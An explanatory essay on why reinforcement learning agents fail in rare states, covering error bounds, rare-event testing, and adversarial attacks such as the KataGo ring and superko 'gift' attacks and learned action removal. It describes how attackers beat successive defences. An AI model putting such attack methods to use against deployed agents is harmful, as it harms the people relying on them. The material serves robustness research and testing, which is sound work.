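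Lipton and colleagues demonstrated the failure on *Adventure Seeker*, a toy problem they designed with one continuous state variable and two actions. Its exact solution is known, but DQN kept returning to the disaster throughout training. They found similar behaviour in Cart-Pole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart.

Their remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network that estimates the probability F(s) that a disaster will follow within a set number of steps. After each disaster, the algorithm puts the states just before it into a danger buffer. Earlier states, and those from episodes without a disaster, go into a safe buffer. The fear network trains on equal numbers from both. Because disasters are rare, the danger buffer can keep every example, however long ago it occurred. Q-learning then uses the target

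r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The agent thus receives a warning before it reaches the disaster, even if the replay buffer no longer contains one.

The penalty could make the agent too cautious, but Lipton and colleagues proved a limit on the lost reward when rewards lie between 0 and 1. If an optimal policy spends at most a share p of its time in dangerous states and the fear network is accurate, the policy that is optimal with the penalty loses at most λp in average reward per step. With λ = 10 and p = 0.001, the loss is at most 0.01. They also proved that the loss from errors in the fear network shrinks as the number of training examples grows. However, their proof assumes the examples are a representative sample of the states that the final policy visits, and the algorithm takes half of them from the danger buffer.

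On the toy problems, agents with intrinsic fear learned to avoid disasters indefinitely. Lipton and colleagues also tested the method on Atari games, counting every lost life as a disaster. It raised the score in Seaquest and Asteroids, and also reduced the number of disasters in Asteroids. The largest improvement was in Freeway. But if the fear network covers too few steps before a disaster, it responds only once the disaster is inevitable, and the penalty doesn't seem to help. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) also explores fear as an internal signal for reinforcement learning agents, drawing on the biology of fear.

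Intrinsic fear preserves what the agent has learned from past disasters, but it relies on someone specifying which states count as disasters and on the agent having experienced them. For a kind of disaster that never occurred in training, the fear network has to extrapolate, just as the Q-network does.

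## How much does an error in the values cost in behaviour?

An agent uses its Q-values only to pick an action, so an error reduces its reward only if it changes which action has the highest estimate. The amount of reward lost then depends on how much worse the chosen action is and how often the agent repeats the mistake.

### The cost of acting on slightly wrong values

Suppose every estimate Q(s, a) is within Δ of Q*(s, a), and the agent follows the greedy policy. In some state s, let a be the action it takes and a* an optimal one. The agent takes a because Q(s, a) is at least as high as Q(s, a*). Therefore

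Q*(s, a) ≥ Q(s, a) − Δ ≥ Q(s, a*) − Δ ≥ Q*(s, a*) − 2Δ

In the worst case, the agent underrates the optimal action by Δ and overrates the other one by Δ. The wrong choice then costs 2Δ, provided that the agent acts optimally from the next step on. But it may lose another 2Δ at the next step, and again at the one after that. With discounting, the total loss is at most

2Δ + γ2Δ + γ²2Δ + … = 2Δ/(1−γ)

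Singh and Yee published a bound of this kind in 1994. For γ = 0.99 and Δ = 0.1, the bound is 20. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, values can't exceed 100, so an error of a thousandth of that maximum can reduce the expected return by a fifth of the maximum.

The loss can be that large. Suppose a problem has one state and two actions, which earn rewards of 0.2 and 0 and both lead back to that state. With γ = 0.99, the first action is worth 20 and the second 0.99 × 20 = 19.8. If the agent underrates the first by 0.1 and overrates the second by 0.1, both estimates are 19.9, and it may choose the second action every time. It then earns nothing instead of 20, although each choice loses only 0.2.

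If the errors were slightly smaller than 0.1, the first action would have the higher estimated value and the agent would lose nothing. In general, the greedy action in a state is certain to be right if the errors there are smaller than half the action gap, which is the difference in Q* between the best and second-best actions. This is why errors below about 4.5 do no harm in Fault. The agent may still lose reward through mistakes in later states.

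The same reasoning gives the exact loss as well as a bound. With each wrong choice, the agent loses the difference in Q* between the best action and the one it took. Its total loss from any starting state is the discounted sum of these differences along its path.

### Why many errors cost little

*Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (Farahmand, Precup and colleagues, 2014) describes a trade-off involving the action gap, which is the difference in value between two actions. As the gap grows, choosing the worse action loses more value, but the agent is less likely to confuse the two.

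Suppose a problem has two actions per state, the gaps between their values are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and Δ = 0.1. The agent can choose wrongly only where the gap is at most 0.2, which is in 2% of states, and a mistake there loses 0.1 on average. If its visits follow the same distribution, choosing wrongly in all of these states would lose an average of 0.002 per step. With γ = 0.99, the total loss would be 0.2, compared with a worst case of 20. Halving Δ halves both the share of risky states and the average loss per mistake, so the total loss falls to a quarter.

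Farahmand and colleagues express this as the condition that the probability of a gap between 0 and u is at most c × u^z, for some constants c and z. In the example, z = 1. Every problem meets the condition with c = 1 and z = 0, but then the condition gives no advantage. Kolomeytsev (2026) proved in *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* that under a similar condition the average one-step loss is at most proportional to Δ^(1+z), where Δ is the error in the scores the agent uses to rank its actions. Kolomeytsev also constructed problems in which the loss grows at exactly this rate, so the exponent can't be improved.

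A large gap protects an agent only if its errors there are small, and rare states often have both large gaps and large errors. An agent that has tried "continue" three times in Fault and received +1 each time may overrate it by 10.1, which is more than the gap of 9.1.

Weighting mistakes by how much value they lose doesn't solve this problem either. Farahmand and colleagues train a policy to imitate the greedy actions in a sample of states, and they weight each mistake by the estimated gap. A policy that can't be right everywhere then makes its mistakes where the gap is small. But a state's total weight also depends on how often it appears in the sample. Suppose the machine in the fault example also had a choice to make in Normal, with a gap of just 0.01. A mistake there would count for 0.01 × 0.999 ≈ 0.010, and the mistake in Fault for 9.1 × 0.001 ≈ 0.009. If the policy could get only one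 of the two right, training would favour getting Normal right.

### How errors build up over repeated updates

A learner that uses bootstrapping builds its values in many rounds. Each round starts from the previous estimates and adds an error of its own. Let δ be the largest error that any round adds. An exact Bellman update would shrink the value error from Δ to at most γΔ, and the new error then adds up to δ. After many rounds, the value error is therefore at most

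δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1−γ)

which is 10 for γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1. Acting greedily on these values multiplies the error by up to 2/(1−γ) once more.

The usual form of the bound is for methods that estimate one value per state and find the best action by looking one step ahead. The extra step discounts the error once, so the loss in the long run is at most

2γδ/(1−γ)²

This holds both for value iteration, which repeats the Bellman update, and for policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and switching to the policy that is greedy for the resulting values (Scherrer, 2018, *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms*). With the same numbers the bound is 1,980, which is useless because no policy can lose more than 100 here. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 20 would require a δ of about 0.001, a hundred-thousandth of the scale.

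Real losses are usually far smaller than the worst case, which requires errors in the same direction every round. In a state whose only action leads back to itself, if each round adds an independent error with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the accumulated error has a standard deviation of only about 0.7. An error of +0.1 every round would accumulate to 10. Sampling noise can average out in this way. Representation error is more dangerous, because a network that can't express the right value for a state may miss it in the same direction every time.

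In policy iteration, a tiny difference in values can also become a large one in one round. *Approximate Modified Policy Iteration* (Scherrer, Gabillon and colleagues, 2012) gives an example with two states, where each step earns 0 in the first and 1 in the second, and the agent can stay or switch. If it rates the first state a millionth higher than the second, the greedy policy goes to the first state and stays there, which with γ = 0.9 is worth 0 from the first state and 1 from the second. If it rates the second state a millionth higher, the new policy is worth 9 and 10. The usual argument that every round shrinks the differences therefore fails for policy iteration. Scherrer and colleagues used a different argument to show that the final loss is still at most a fixed multiple of the largest error.

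Recent errors matter more than old ones, because each round shrinks the errors left from earlier rounds. With γ = 0.99, an error made 500 rounds before the end has less than 1% of the weight of one made in the last round. Farahmand and colleagues conclude that a learner with a limited number of samples should use more of them in later rounds.

### Average errors and the concentrability coefficient

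All these bounds use the largest error in any state, but training a neural network reduces an average error over the data. Rémi Munos and others therefore derived bounds for average errors, which Scherrer summarises in the form

average loss ≤ (2γC^(1/p)/(1−γ)²) × average error

The average error is the error that a round of updates adds, averaged over the training data. For p = 1 it is the mean absolute error, and for p = 2 the root mean squared error. The average loss is taken over whichever starting states the guarantee should cover.

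In its simplest version, the concentrability coefficient C is the largest factor by which any policy, including one that changes from step to step, can make a state-action pair more frequent at any step than it is in the training data. If C is 4, a pair that makes up 1% of the data can occur with a probability of at most 4% at any step, so an error in its value can't matter much more than its weight in the average suggests.

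The coefficient C is modest when transitions are quite random and the data are varied. *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability* (Xie and Jiang, 2021) bounds it by the product of one factor for states and one for actions. Suppose there are ten states, each making up a tenth of the data, and the probability of starting in or moving to any given state is never above 0.2. The factor for states is then 0.2/0.1 = 2. If the behaviour policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, the factor for actions is also 2, so C is at most 4. With p = 2, this at most doubles the bound.

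In the fault example, C depends on where the agent starts. Suppose the data come from an agent that prefers "stop" and takes "continue" in Fault about once in 20,000 steps. If the agent starts in Normal, its probability of being in Fault at any particular step is at most 0.001 under any policy, so C is about 0.001 × 20,000 = 20. If it starts in Fault, it can take "continue" immediately, so C is about 20,000. If the data contain no "continue" in Fault, C is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee, however small the average error.

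Because of the factor of 20,000, a large error can have little effect on the average. If the agent overrates "continue" in Fault by 10.1 and all its other values are right, the mean absolute error over the data is only about 0.0005, but its greedy policy still continues in every Fault.

For some problems, no data set can make C finite. In Scherrer's example, the starting state has infinitely many actions, each of which always leads to a different state. For each of these states, some policy reaches it with probability 1. But the states' shares of the data can't add up to more than 1, so some of the shares must be arbitrarily close to zero. With only 1,000 actions, the best possible data set covers the 1,000 states equally, and C is still at least 1,000.

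Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, give a current version of the bound for fitted Q-iteration, which trains a network in each round on targets computed from the previous round's network. After J rounds with fresh data and rewards between 0 and R, the expected average loss in Q-values is at most

(2γC/(1−γ)²) × √(A + 2S + O) + 4γ^(J+1)R/(1−γ)²

Here A is the squared representation error, S is the error from limited samples and O is the error from imperfect optimisation. The expression under the root is the largest such sum in any round, and C is a version of the coefficient that averages over future steps. The last term shrinks with more rounds, and for γ = 0.99 and R = 1 it falls below 1 after about 1,050 rounds.

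Poor coverage, measured by C, multiplies the whole root rather than adding another term to the sum. A larger network can reduce A, more samples of the same kind can reduce S and longer optimisation can reduce O, but none of these changes C. If the data miss a state that some policy can reach, C is infinite.

### Which policies do the data have to cover?

The proofs require coverage of every policy, even absurd ones, because the learner's policy can change completely from one round to the next, and nobody knows in advance which states it will lead to.

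Conservative policy iteration, which Kakade and Langford proposed in 2002, mixes a little of each new greedy policy into the current one instead of switching to it entirely. Scherrer shows that the guarantee for this more cautious method places a much weaker requirement on the data, which need only cover the states an optimal policy would visit. Suitable data always exist, since the optimal policy's own visits give a coefficient of 1. Pessimistic learning from fixed data also requires coverage only of a good policy.

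The drawback of the conservative method is that it may take much longer. Suppose values go up to 100, γ = 0.99 and each greedy step has an average error of 0.1. Ordinary policy iteration comes close to its long-run guarantee after about 700 rounds, whereas the upper limit for the conservative method is about 71 million rounds.

Scherrer's *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes* (2014) compares further alternatives. One keeps every policy it produces and runs them in sequence, newest first. Its guarantee is almost as good as that of the conservative method, and it needs about as few rounds as ordinary policy iteration, but it has to store hundreds of policies in an example like this one. A variant stores only a fixed number of recent policies, which saves memory but brings back some dependence on the policies that the data don't cover.

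### Deep value learning

Kolomeytsev applies this kind of analysis to deep V-learning, which is used in navigation. The network estimates the value of each state. To score an action, the agent uses a model to predict the reward and the next state, then adds the predicted reward to the discounted value of the next state.

The analysis divides the error of each round into six parts:

- The network doesn't fit its targets exactly.
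- The learner reuses recorded transitions, including their chance outcomes.
- Some targets rely on outdated values or on predicted next states.
- The replay buffer contains actions from older policies.
- The agent picks actions with inaccurate scores.
- It also explores.

The bound on the loss is a weighted sum of these errors, with weights that depend on coverage. Kolomeytsev assumes tasks of at most H steps, so only errors from the last H − 1 rounds of updates count. Each round moves an error back by one step, and older errors have already moved past the start of the task.

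Exploration distorts the values in this method even with unlimited data. The target for a state comes from whatever action the agent took there, so the network learns an average that includes random actions. In Fault, with an exploration rate of 0.1, the average target is 0.1 × 9.1/2 ≈ 0.46 below the value of the best action. Q-learning with a table avoids this because it has a separate entry for each action.

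An error in the model can also cause a lasting loss. Kolomeytsev constructs a three-step problem in which everything is exact except two predicted rewards, each off by, say, 0.1. These errors make the agent choose an ending worth about 0.8 over one worth 1 in one of the later states. The network therefore learns too low a value for that state, and at the start the agent prefers another route, to an ending worth only slightly more than 0.8. With γ = 0.99, the loss is about 0.198 however long training continues. It remains even if the final policy scores its actions with a perfect model, because the learned values are still wrong.

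Kolomeytsev shows separately that the bound's dependence on the number of steps and its dependence on the action gap can't be improved. It is an open question whether any single problem reaches the full bound.

### A small average loss and a large loss in Fault

The fault example is small enough to calculate the loss exactly. Let N and F be the values of Normal and Fault under a fixed policy, and let x be the average reward of its action in Fault, which is 0 for "stop" and −9.1 for "continue". Then

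N = 1 + 0.9 × (0.999N + 0.001F) and F = x + 0.9N

Substituting the second equation into the first gives N = (1 + 0.0009x)/0.10009.

| State | Share of steps | Value if the agent always stops | Value if it always continues | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 99.9% | 9.99 | 9.91 | 0.08 |
| Fault | 0.1% | 8.99 | −0.18 | 9.17 |

Always continuing in Fault lowers the value of Normal by less than 1%, but it eliminates the value of Fault, which falls to −0.18. This is slightly below Q* for "continue" (−0.11) because Q* is calculated for an agent that continues only once and stops in all later Faults.

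The two losses differ because the agent makes the same mistake at different times. If it starts in Fault, it loses 9.1 immediately and a little more from later Faults. If it starts in Normal, the next Fault is on average 1,000 steps away, so discounting removes most of the loss.

More generally, if a policy's average loss is L and a state makes up a share d of the visits in that average, the loss in that state can't exceed L/d. In the fault example, the average loss over all steps is about 0.091, so the loss in Fault is at most about 91. The actual loss is a tenth of that, because nine tenths of the average comes from Normal, where the loss is due only to future Faults.

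The limit is exact if one counts the loss from each wrong choice only at the step where the agent makes it. Continuing lowers the average reward by 0.0091 per step. Every wrong choice happens in Fault, so dividing by 0.001, the fraction of steps spent there, gives the full loss of 9.1 per wrong choice. If Faults came once in a million steps, each mistake would lose as much reward, but the average reward would fall by only 0.0000091 per step. An average loss of 0.01 per step therefore limits the loss from a wrong choice to 10 in a state that occurs once in a thousand steps, but only to 10,000 in a state that occurs once in a million.

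## How do trained agents fail in rare situations, and why does testing miss it?

An agent with a good average score can still choose badly in a state it rarely encounters, because even a large loss there has little effect on the average. A test of ordinary length may never reach that state and so may not reveal the error.

Suppose an agent fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that N trials pass without a failure is

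(1−p)ᴺ ≈ e^(−pN)

which drops to 5% when N is about 3/p. To exclude a failure rate of p with 95% confidence, a tester therefore needs about 3/p trials without a failure. A million clean trials exclude only rates above about three in a million.

In the fault example, the policy that always continues receives the −100 about once in 10,000 steps, so a test needs about 30,000 steps to have a 95% chance of exposing it. In a shorter test, this policy can even score higher than the policy that stops. A 10,000-step test includes about ten Faults, and there is a 35% chance that continuing earns +1 in all of them. The policy that always continues then scores about 10,000, compared with about 9,990 for the policy that stops.

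If the tester started every trial in Fault, 29 trials would be enough, since 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047. But the tester would have to know beforehand to check Fault.

A test result also applies only to the version of the agent that was tested. A single update to a deep network can change the greedy action in many states, so a tester who resumes training after a test with no failures has to start the test over.

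### Learning where to look from weaker agents

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, consider a self-driving car for which one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million accident-free miles. The car is worth deploying only if it causes less than one accident per 100 million miles. By the 3/p rule, confirming this takes about 300 million miles without an accident.

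They measured the problem on two simulated tasks. A humanoid had to stand without falling, starting from a random standing pose, and a car had to follow a randomly generated track without hitting a wall. After just under 300,000 episodes of training, the median of five humanoid agents fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A test of 300,000 episodes would have a 6.5% chance of seeing no falls, and a test of 30,000 episodes would have about a 75% chance.

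To find failures sooner, Uesato and colleagues trained a second network, the failure predictor, to estimate the probability f(x) that the agent fails from starting condition x. The final agent fails too rarely to provide enough examples, only two or three times in 300,000 episodes. They therefore trained the predictor on failures already recorded during the agent's training, when earlier versions failed far more often. The predictor's inputs are the starting condition, the stage of training and, where the agent explored with added noise, the amount of noise.

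Suppose the probability of failure is the difficulty of the start multiplied by the weakness of the agent. A version that fails 100 times as often as the final agent then supplies 100 times as many examples of difficult starts. These examples are little help in estimating how weak the final agent is, but the search for dangerous starts doesn't require that estimate. An agent's weakness multiplies its predicted failure probability by the same factor at every start, so it doesn't change which start ranks as most dangerous.

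The search draws many starting conditions at random, runs the agent only on the one with the highest predicted failure probability, and repeats this until the agent fails. In the median case, it needed 198 times fewer episodes than random testing in driving and 3,100 times fewer in the humanoid task. The median humanoid agent needed 33 episodes instead of 110,000. Testing time fell by a smaller factor because the predictor had to be trained first. Training took 70 minutes and the search took 6, compared with 77 hours for random testing.

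A simpler method reruns the starting conditions that led to falls during training. In the median humanoid case, it took about 10,000 episodes to find a failure. It found no failures for one of the five agents, since an agent can learn to handle the starts it failed on and still fail on others.

Finding a failure doesn't tell the tester how often failures occur. The search favours difficult starts, so its raw share of failures is far too high. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each failure a weight, namely the natural probability of its starting condition divided by its probability in the test. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 one-step trials of the bad policy in the fault example and starts half of them in Fault, where the machine naturally spends 0.1% of its steps. About 50 of the 500 trials in Fault end in a −100, each with a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The estimated failure rate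 is

50 × 0.002 / 1000 = 0.0001

which is correct.

The estimate is right on average for any test distribution that includes every start from which the agent can fail. Uesato and colleagues show that it is least noisy if the tester multiplies the natural probability of each start by √f(x). They compared how many episodes their method and random testing need for a 95% chance of being within a factor of three of the truth. In the humanoid task, their method needed 15,000 episodes and random testing needed 510,000, a 34-fold gain. In driving, their method needed 750 and random testing 11,000, a 14-fold gain. These gains are much smaller than for the search because a search ends at the first failure, while an estimate has to include every kind of failure. If the predictor misses one kind, the tester will probably never sample it and the estimate will be too low.

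Random testing also makes it hard to choose between agents. Among 50 versions of the humanoid agent, 36 never failed under random testing, so the tester had no basis for choosing among those 36. Selecting a version using estimates based on the failure predictor gave one that was more than three times as reliable as the one selected using random testing.

All these gains depend on earlier versions failing in much the same way as the final agent. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method is insufficient if the failures look nothing alike. For example, a stronger agent may reach states that its weaker versions never saw, so the training records contain no failures from those states.

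Later methods can search for failures without such records. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that needs no training and works with any agent architecture. It finds situations in which agents play badly against others by using quality-diversity search, which collects many different solutions instead of a single best one. To estimate how often these failures occur, a tester still needs to weight them by the natural probability of each situation.

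### When an opponent looks for the failure

The 3/p rule assumes that each situation is as likely in later use as in the test, but an opponent can change those probabilities. Suppose someone learns to trigger a fault whenever the machine is in Normal. Every second step is then a Fault, and the policy that always continues receives the −100 once in 20 steps instead of once in 10,000. Its average reward falls from 0.99 to −4.05 per step, although the agent has not changed.

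If failures happen by chance, a tester needs to know how often they occur. That rate in ordinary use matters little against an opponent. The tester then needs to know whether a losing situation exists, whether the opponent can bring it about, and how much work it takes to find.

The best-documented case is in the board game Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network gives a probability for each move and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, KataGo uses the network to search through possible continuations, and each search step is called a visit. As with Q-learning, the program's own behaviour determines which situations it learns about, although the training method is different.

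In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could therefore run the network on any position, but they had no access to its weights.

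Their first adversary used 0.13% as much training computation as KataGo and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo a fixed rule against such passes, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against it.

When researchers repeated the attack on the protected version of KataGo, the new adversary learned to exploit a different weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large group in a ring around some of the adversary's stones, then captures the whole ring.

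| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| Protected | no search | 1,048 of 1,048 |
| Unprotected | no search | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| Protected | 4,096 | 1,007 of 1,052 (95.7%) |
| Unprotected | 4,096 | 973 of 1,000 (97.3%) |
| Unprotected | 1 million | 41 of 50 (82%) |
| Unprotected | 10 million | 36 of 50 (72%) |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million visits, one move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. Yet the adversary trained against KataGo plays Go so poorly that amateurs beat it. Its training used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's.

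KataGo's estimated chance of winning is above 99% for most of a game that it goes on to lose, and often drops sharply only one move before the capture. More search helps somewhat, but the search evaluates the positions it reaches with the same network that misjudges the ring.

A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer. The expert won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. Other people have since used the attack against several other leading Go programs.

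KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts had played against it or used it to analyse games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before. Those games were in effect a very long test, but ordinary play rarely produces the kind of ring the attack needs.

Wang and colleagues also conclude from the Go experiments that different versions of KataGo have weaknesses of their own, which counts against the assumption that old and new agents fail alike. An adversary trained against the latest KataGo did well against a version from about a quarter of the way through training, but not against a much earlier one. Adversaries trained early on against that much earlier version did poorly against the two later ones. The weaker versions were still useful for training the adversary. A beginner loses almost every game against the latest KataGo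 and learns little about how to win, so the adversary started against an early version and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

### How did KataGo's defences fare?

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began starting 0.08% of its self-play games, and later a few tenths of a percent, from hand-written positions that contained rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a KataGo network with 32 visits. But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new networks, and it then won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits.

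In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions that had this defence and tested two further defences. In one, KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. For the other, they trained a new Go program that used a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. They trained new adversaries against each defence, because a defence that stops only a known attack offers little protection against an opponent who can adapt.

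| Defence | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Modified ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack, without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | Attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
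| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Modified ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The original adversary never beat the version of KataGo trained on the hand-written positions. After further training, which took 8% of the computation used for the defence, the adversary won 92% of games against that version. Attacks succeed much less often when KataGo searches more. According to *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary, the modified attack on the December 2023 version won 65% of games at 4,096 visits but only 27% at 65,536. Wu then added examples of the new attacks to the training positions, but the adversary with the larger ring still beat the resulting May 2024 version.

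The gift attack relies on a rule called superko, which forbids any move that would repeat an earlier whole-board position. KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones and plays as if it could then take one back, but the rule forbids the recapture, and one of the adversary's groups that had seemed dead survives. The weakness is surprising because KataGo had trained with this rule, and one of the network's inputs marks the moves the rule forbids.

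In the nine-round defence, 18% of KataGo's training games were against the latest adversary. KataGo soon won more than 95% of these games at 256 visits, and each version could also beat the adversaries from earlier rounds. But the ninth adversary still won 90% of its games against the final version, and 42% when KataGo used 65,536 visits. This adversary was trained with 26% as much computation as the program it beat. The separately trained adversary used less than 5%, though its attack almost stopped working at 4,096 visits.

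These rounds also show that testing an agent by attacking it can mislead. The adversaries in the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds did rather badly, so the versions of KataGo they faced looked robust, but the ninth adversary then beat all of those versions. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that the weaker adversaries had got stuck during training and that the versions they faced were no more robust than the final one. A failed attack, like a random test that finds no errors, may only mean that the search was too short.

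The defences did increase the computation needed to train a successful adversary, which Tseng and colleagues treat as one measure of robustness. Another measure is whether the program makes game-losing blunders that a human would avoid, and every defended version still made them.

### Why does KataGo misjudge the rings?

In the online discussion of *Beyond the Board*, Wu explains that rings are rare in self-play, so KataGo gets too little data to learn them well, and what it learns from ordinary fights doesn't carry over to them. Rings also vary enormously, including in size, in the number of empty points around each group and in whether the stones inside can survive. Wu expects any one adversary to find one or two of KataGo's many weaknesses, more or less by chance, and exploit those without discovering the rest.

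Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes a similar gap in an earlier KataGo experiment. Self-play had made Go programs very good at ordinary games, but modern programs all failed at one unusual problem. KataGo then trained specifically on this problem for a week, because ordinary games hardly prepared it for such positions.

Another possible cause is the convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points of the board, layer by layer. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails for larger groups. This was plausible because the attack also works against other programs that use convolutional networks.

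The vision transformer results considerably weaken this explanation. Transformers can relate distant points of the board directly, but the new program still lost 78% of games to an adapted ring attack. Even the original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks aren't the cause, but they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer or another architecture would solve the problem.

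Missing positions alone can't explain the results either. During the nine rounds, KataGo played many games that depended on recognising a ring. It learned to handle the rings it met, but new adversaries won with slightly different ones. The differences are subtle to humans, and Tseng and colleagues note that it is easy to tell a novice how to defend against the attack. The error probably arose because rings are rare in self-play. It survives because KataGo generalises poorly, even after training on hundreds of examples, which would have been enough to teach a person the principle.

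Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause. A program that plays only against a copy of itself may settle on a way of judging groups that works in its own games, and neither copy then learns to create the positions where it fails. Their experiments fit this explanation but don't separate it from a more general limitation of deep learning, because the transformer program also learned by self-play. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents instead, but didn't test it.

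The gift attack has a somewhat different cause. In the same discussion of *Beyond the Board*, Wu explains that the shape it uses is fairly common in real games and nearly always harmless, because the version of the superko rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions. When he changed the rule in positions where it did matter, the network's predictions stayed the same. KataGo was therefore familiar with the shape but had not learned the rare combination of shape, move order and rule that makes it dangerous. The mistake becomes visible within two or three moves, so more search corrects it more easily than it corrects a misjudged ring.

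### More recent KataGo results

KataGo has since gained its own transformer networks. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports much stronger analysis and fewer mistakes in complicated fights. This is evidence of better ordinary play, but it doesn't test the ring attack. KataGo's earlier gains in strength hadn't removed its weakness to that attack.

In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in a match with a two-stone handicap in his favor. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), many experts had thought even one win would be a success. In the deciding game he concentrated on territory and avoided aggressive fighting, and his chance of winning never fell below 95% in an AI analysis. Shin said afterwards that he couldn't be confident of consistently beating KataGo with two stones.

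Shin, an exceptional player, needed a head start to compete with KataGo and kept his advantage through good play, so his result mainly reflects KataGo's strength in ordinary games. The expert who used the ring attack was much weaker than Shin but gave KataGo nine stones and still won, by steering the game towards a position that KataGo misjudges. The two players faced different versions of KataGo, so their results aren't directly comparable.

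### Removing actions from tabular and deep agents

All the Go programs in these experiments use deep networks, so the results don't show whether an opponent could do similar damage to an agent that uses a table. In the preprint *When Actions Disappear*, Kujur (2026), an independent researcher, attacked both kinds of agent by removing some of their legal actions. Before the agent chose, an adversary saw its situation and could remove an action. The adversary learned by trial and error which removals harmed the agent's performance most. For comparison, Kujur removed actions from other agents at random.

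The main tests used Leduc poker, a small two-player card game, and versions of it with more cards. For a DQN agent, the average results per hand were:

| Number of decision situations | All actions available | Random removal | Learned removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 50 | −0.10 | −1.17 | −2.57 |
| 389 | −0.15 | −0.60 | −2.74 |
| 1,496 | −0.18 | −0.68 | −3.19 |
| 5,531 | −0.09 | −0.63 | −3.00 |

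With learned removal, the agent lost between 2.2 and 4.8 times as much per hand as with random removal. Tabular Q-learning's average result in the smallest Leduc game also fell, from +0.05 to −3.50. To check that the adversary wasn't just removing more actions, Kujur ran another Q-learning test in which both kinds of removal affected the same number of situations, about 65. The average was −2.32 with learned removal and −1.03 with random removal, so the choice of situations matters.

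The effect also appeared outside poker. On a small grid where one agent tries to reach a goal and another tries to catch it, the first agent's average result was +0.70 when all actions were available, +0.04 when actions were removed at random and −0.58 with learned removal. Always removing the action "up" made almost no difference, because the agent found another route.

Kujur estimates the damage from removing an action as the probability that the agent reaches the situation, multiplied by the difference in value between the best action and the one it has to take instead. If the second-best action remains available, this difference is the action gap. An adversary that follows this formula has little reason to choose a rare situation unless the gap there is very large. In the fault example, removing "stop" does 0.001 × 9.1 = 0.0091 damage per step. Removing an action with a gap of 0.1 from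 a situation that occurs at every other step does more damage, 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 per step.

Kujur's experiment doesn't directly test errors in rare states. In the main tests, the adversary removed actions both during and after training, so the agents were learning a harder game, and part of their loss would remain even if they played it perfectly. Kujur also tested a Q-learning agent that trained normally and lost actions only afterwards, and its result fell from +0.05 to −0.58. Some of this drop may come from inaccurate values for actions the agent had seldom tried, but the experiment doesn't separate that from the direct effect of losing a good action.

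The results suggest that a tester who disables actions at random could greatly underestimate the harm from an opponent who chooses which ones to disable, even if the agent uses a table. Agents trained with randomly missing actions weren't well prepared for such an opponent either. They still averaged −1.82 under learned removal, compared with −2.45 for agents with standard training.

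## What reduces the errors, or the harm they do?

Designers can intervene in three places: the data the agent learns from, its training objective, and the actions it can take once in use. In the fault example, a simulator can produce more Faults, training can limit how often the −100 occurs, and a separate program can block "continue" in Fault. All three require someone to know something in advance about the rare situation, but what they need to know varies a great deal.

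### More data from rare situations

No exploration method can make the machine fault more often, but a simulator can. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, studied simulators in which the designer can raise the probability of a rare event. Suppose the simulated machine moves from Normal to Fault with probability 0.1 instead of 0.001, and the agent prefers "stop" and has an exploration rate of 0.1. Then 10,000 steps give the following:

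| | Probability 0.001 | Probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to Fault | 10 | 909 |
| Tries of "continue" | 0.5 | 45 |
| Chance of never seeing the −100 | 95% | 1% |

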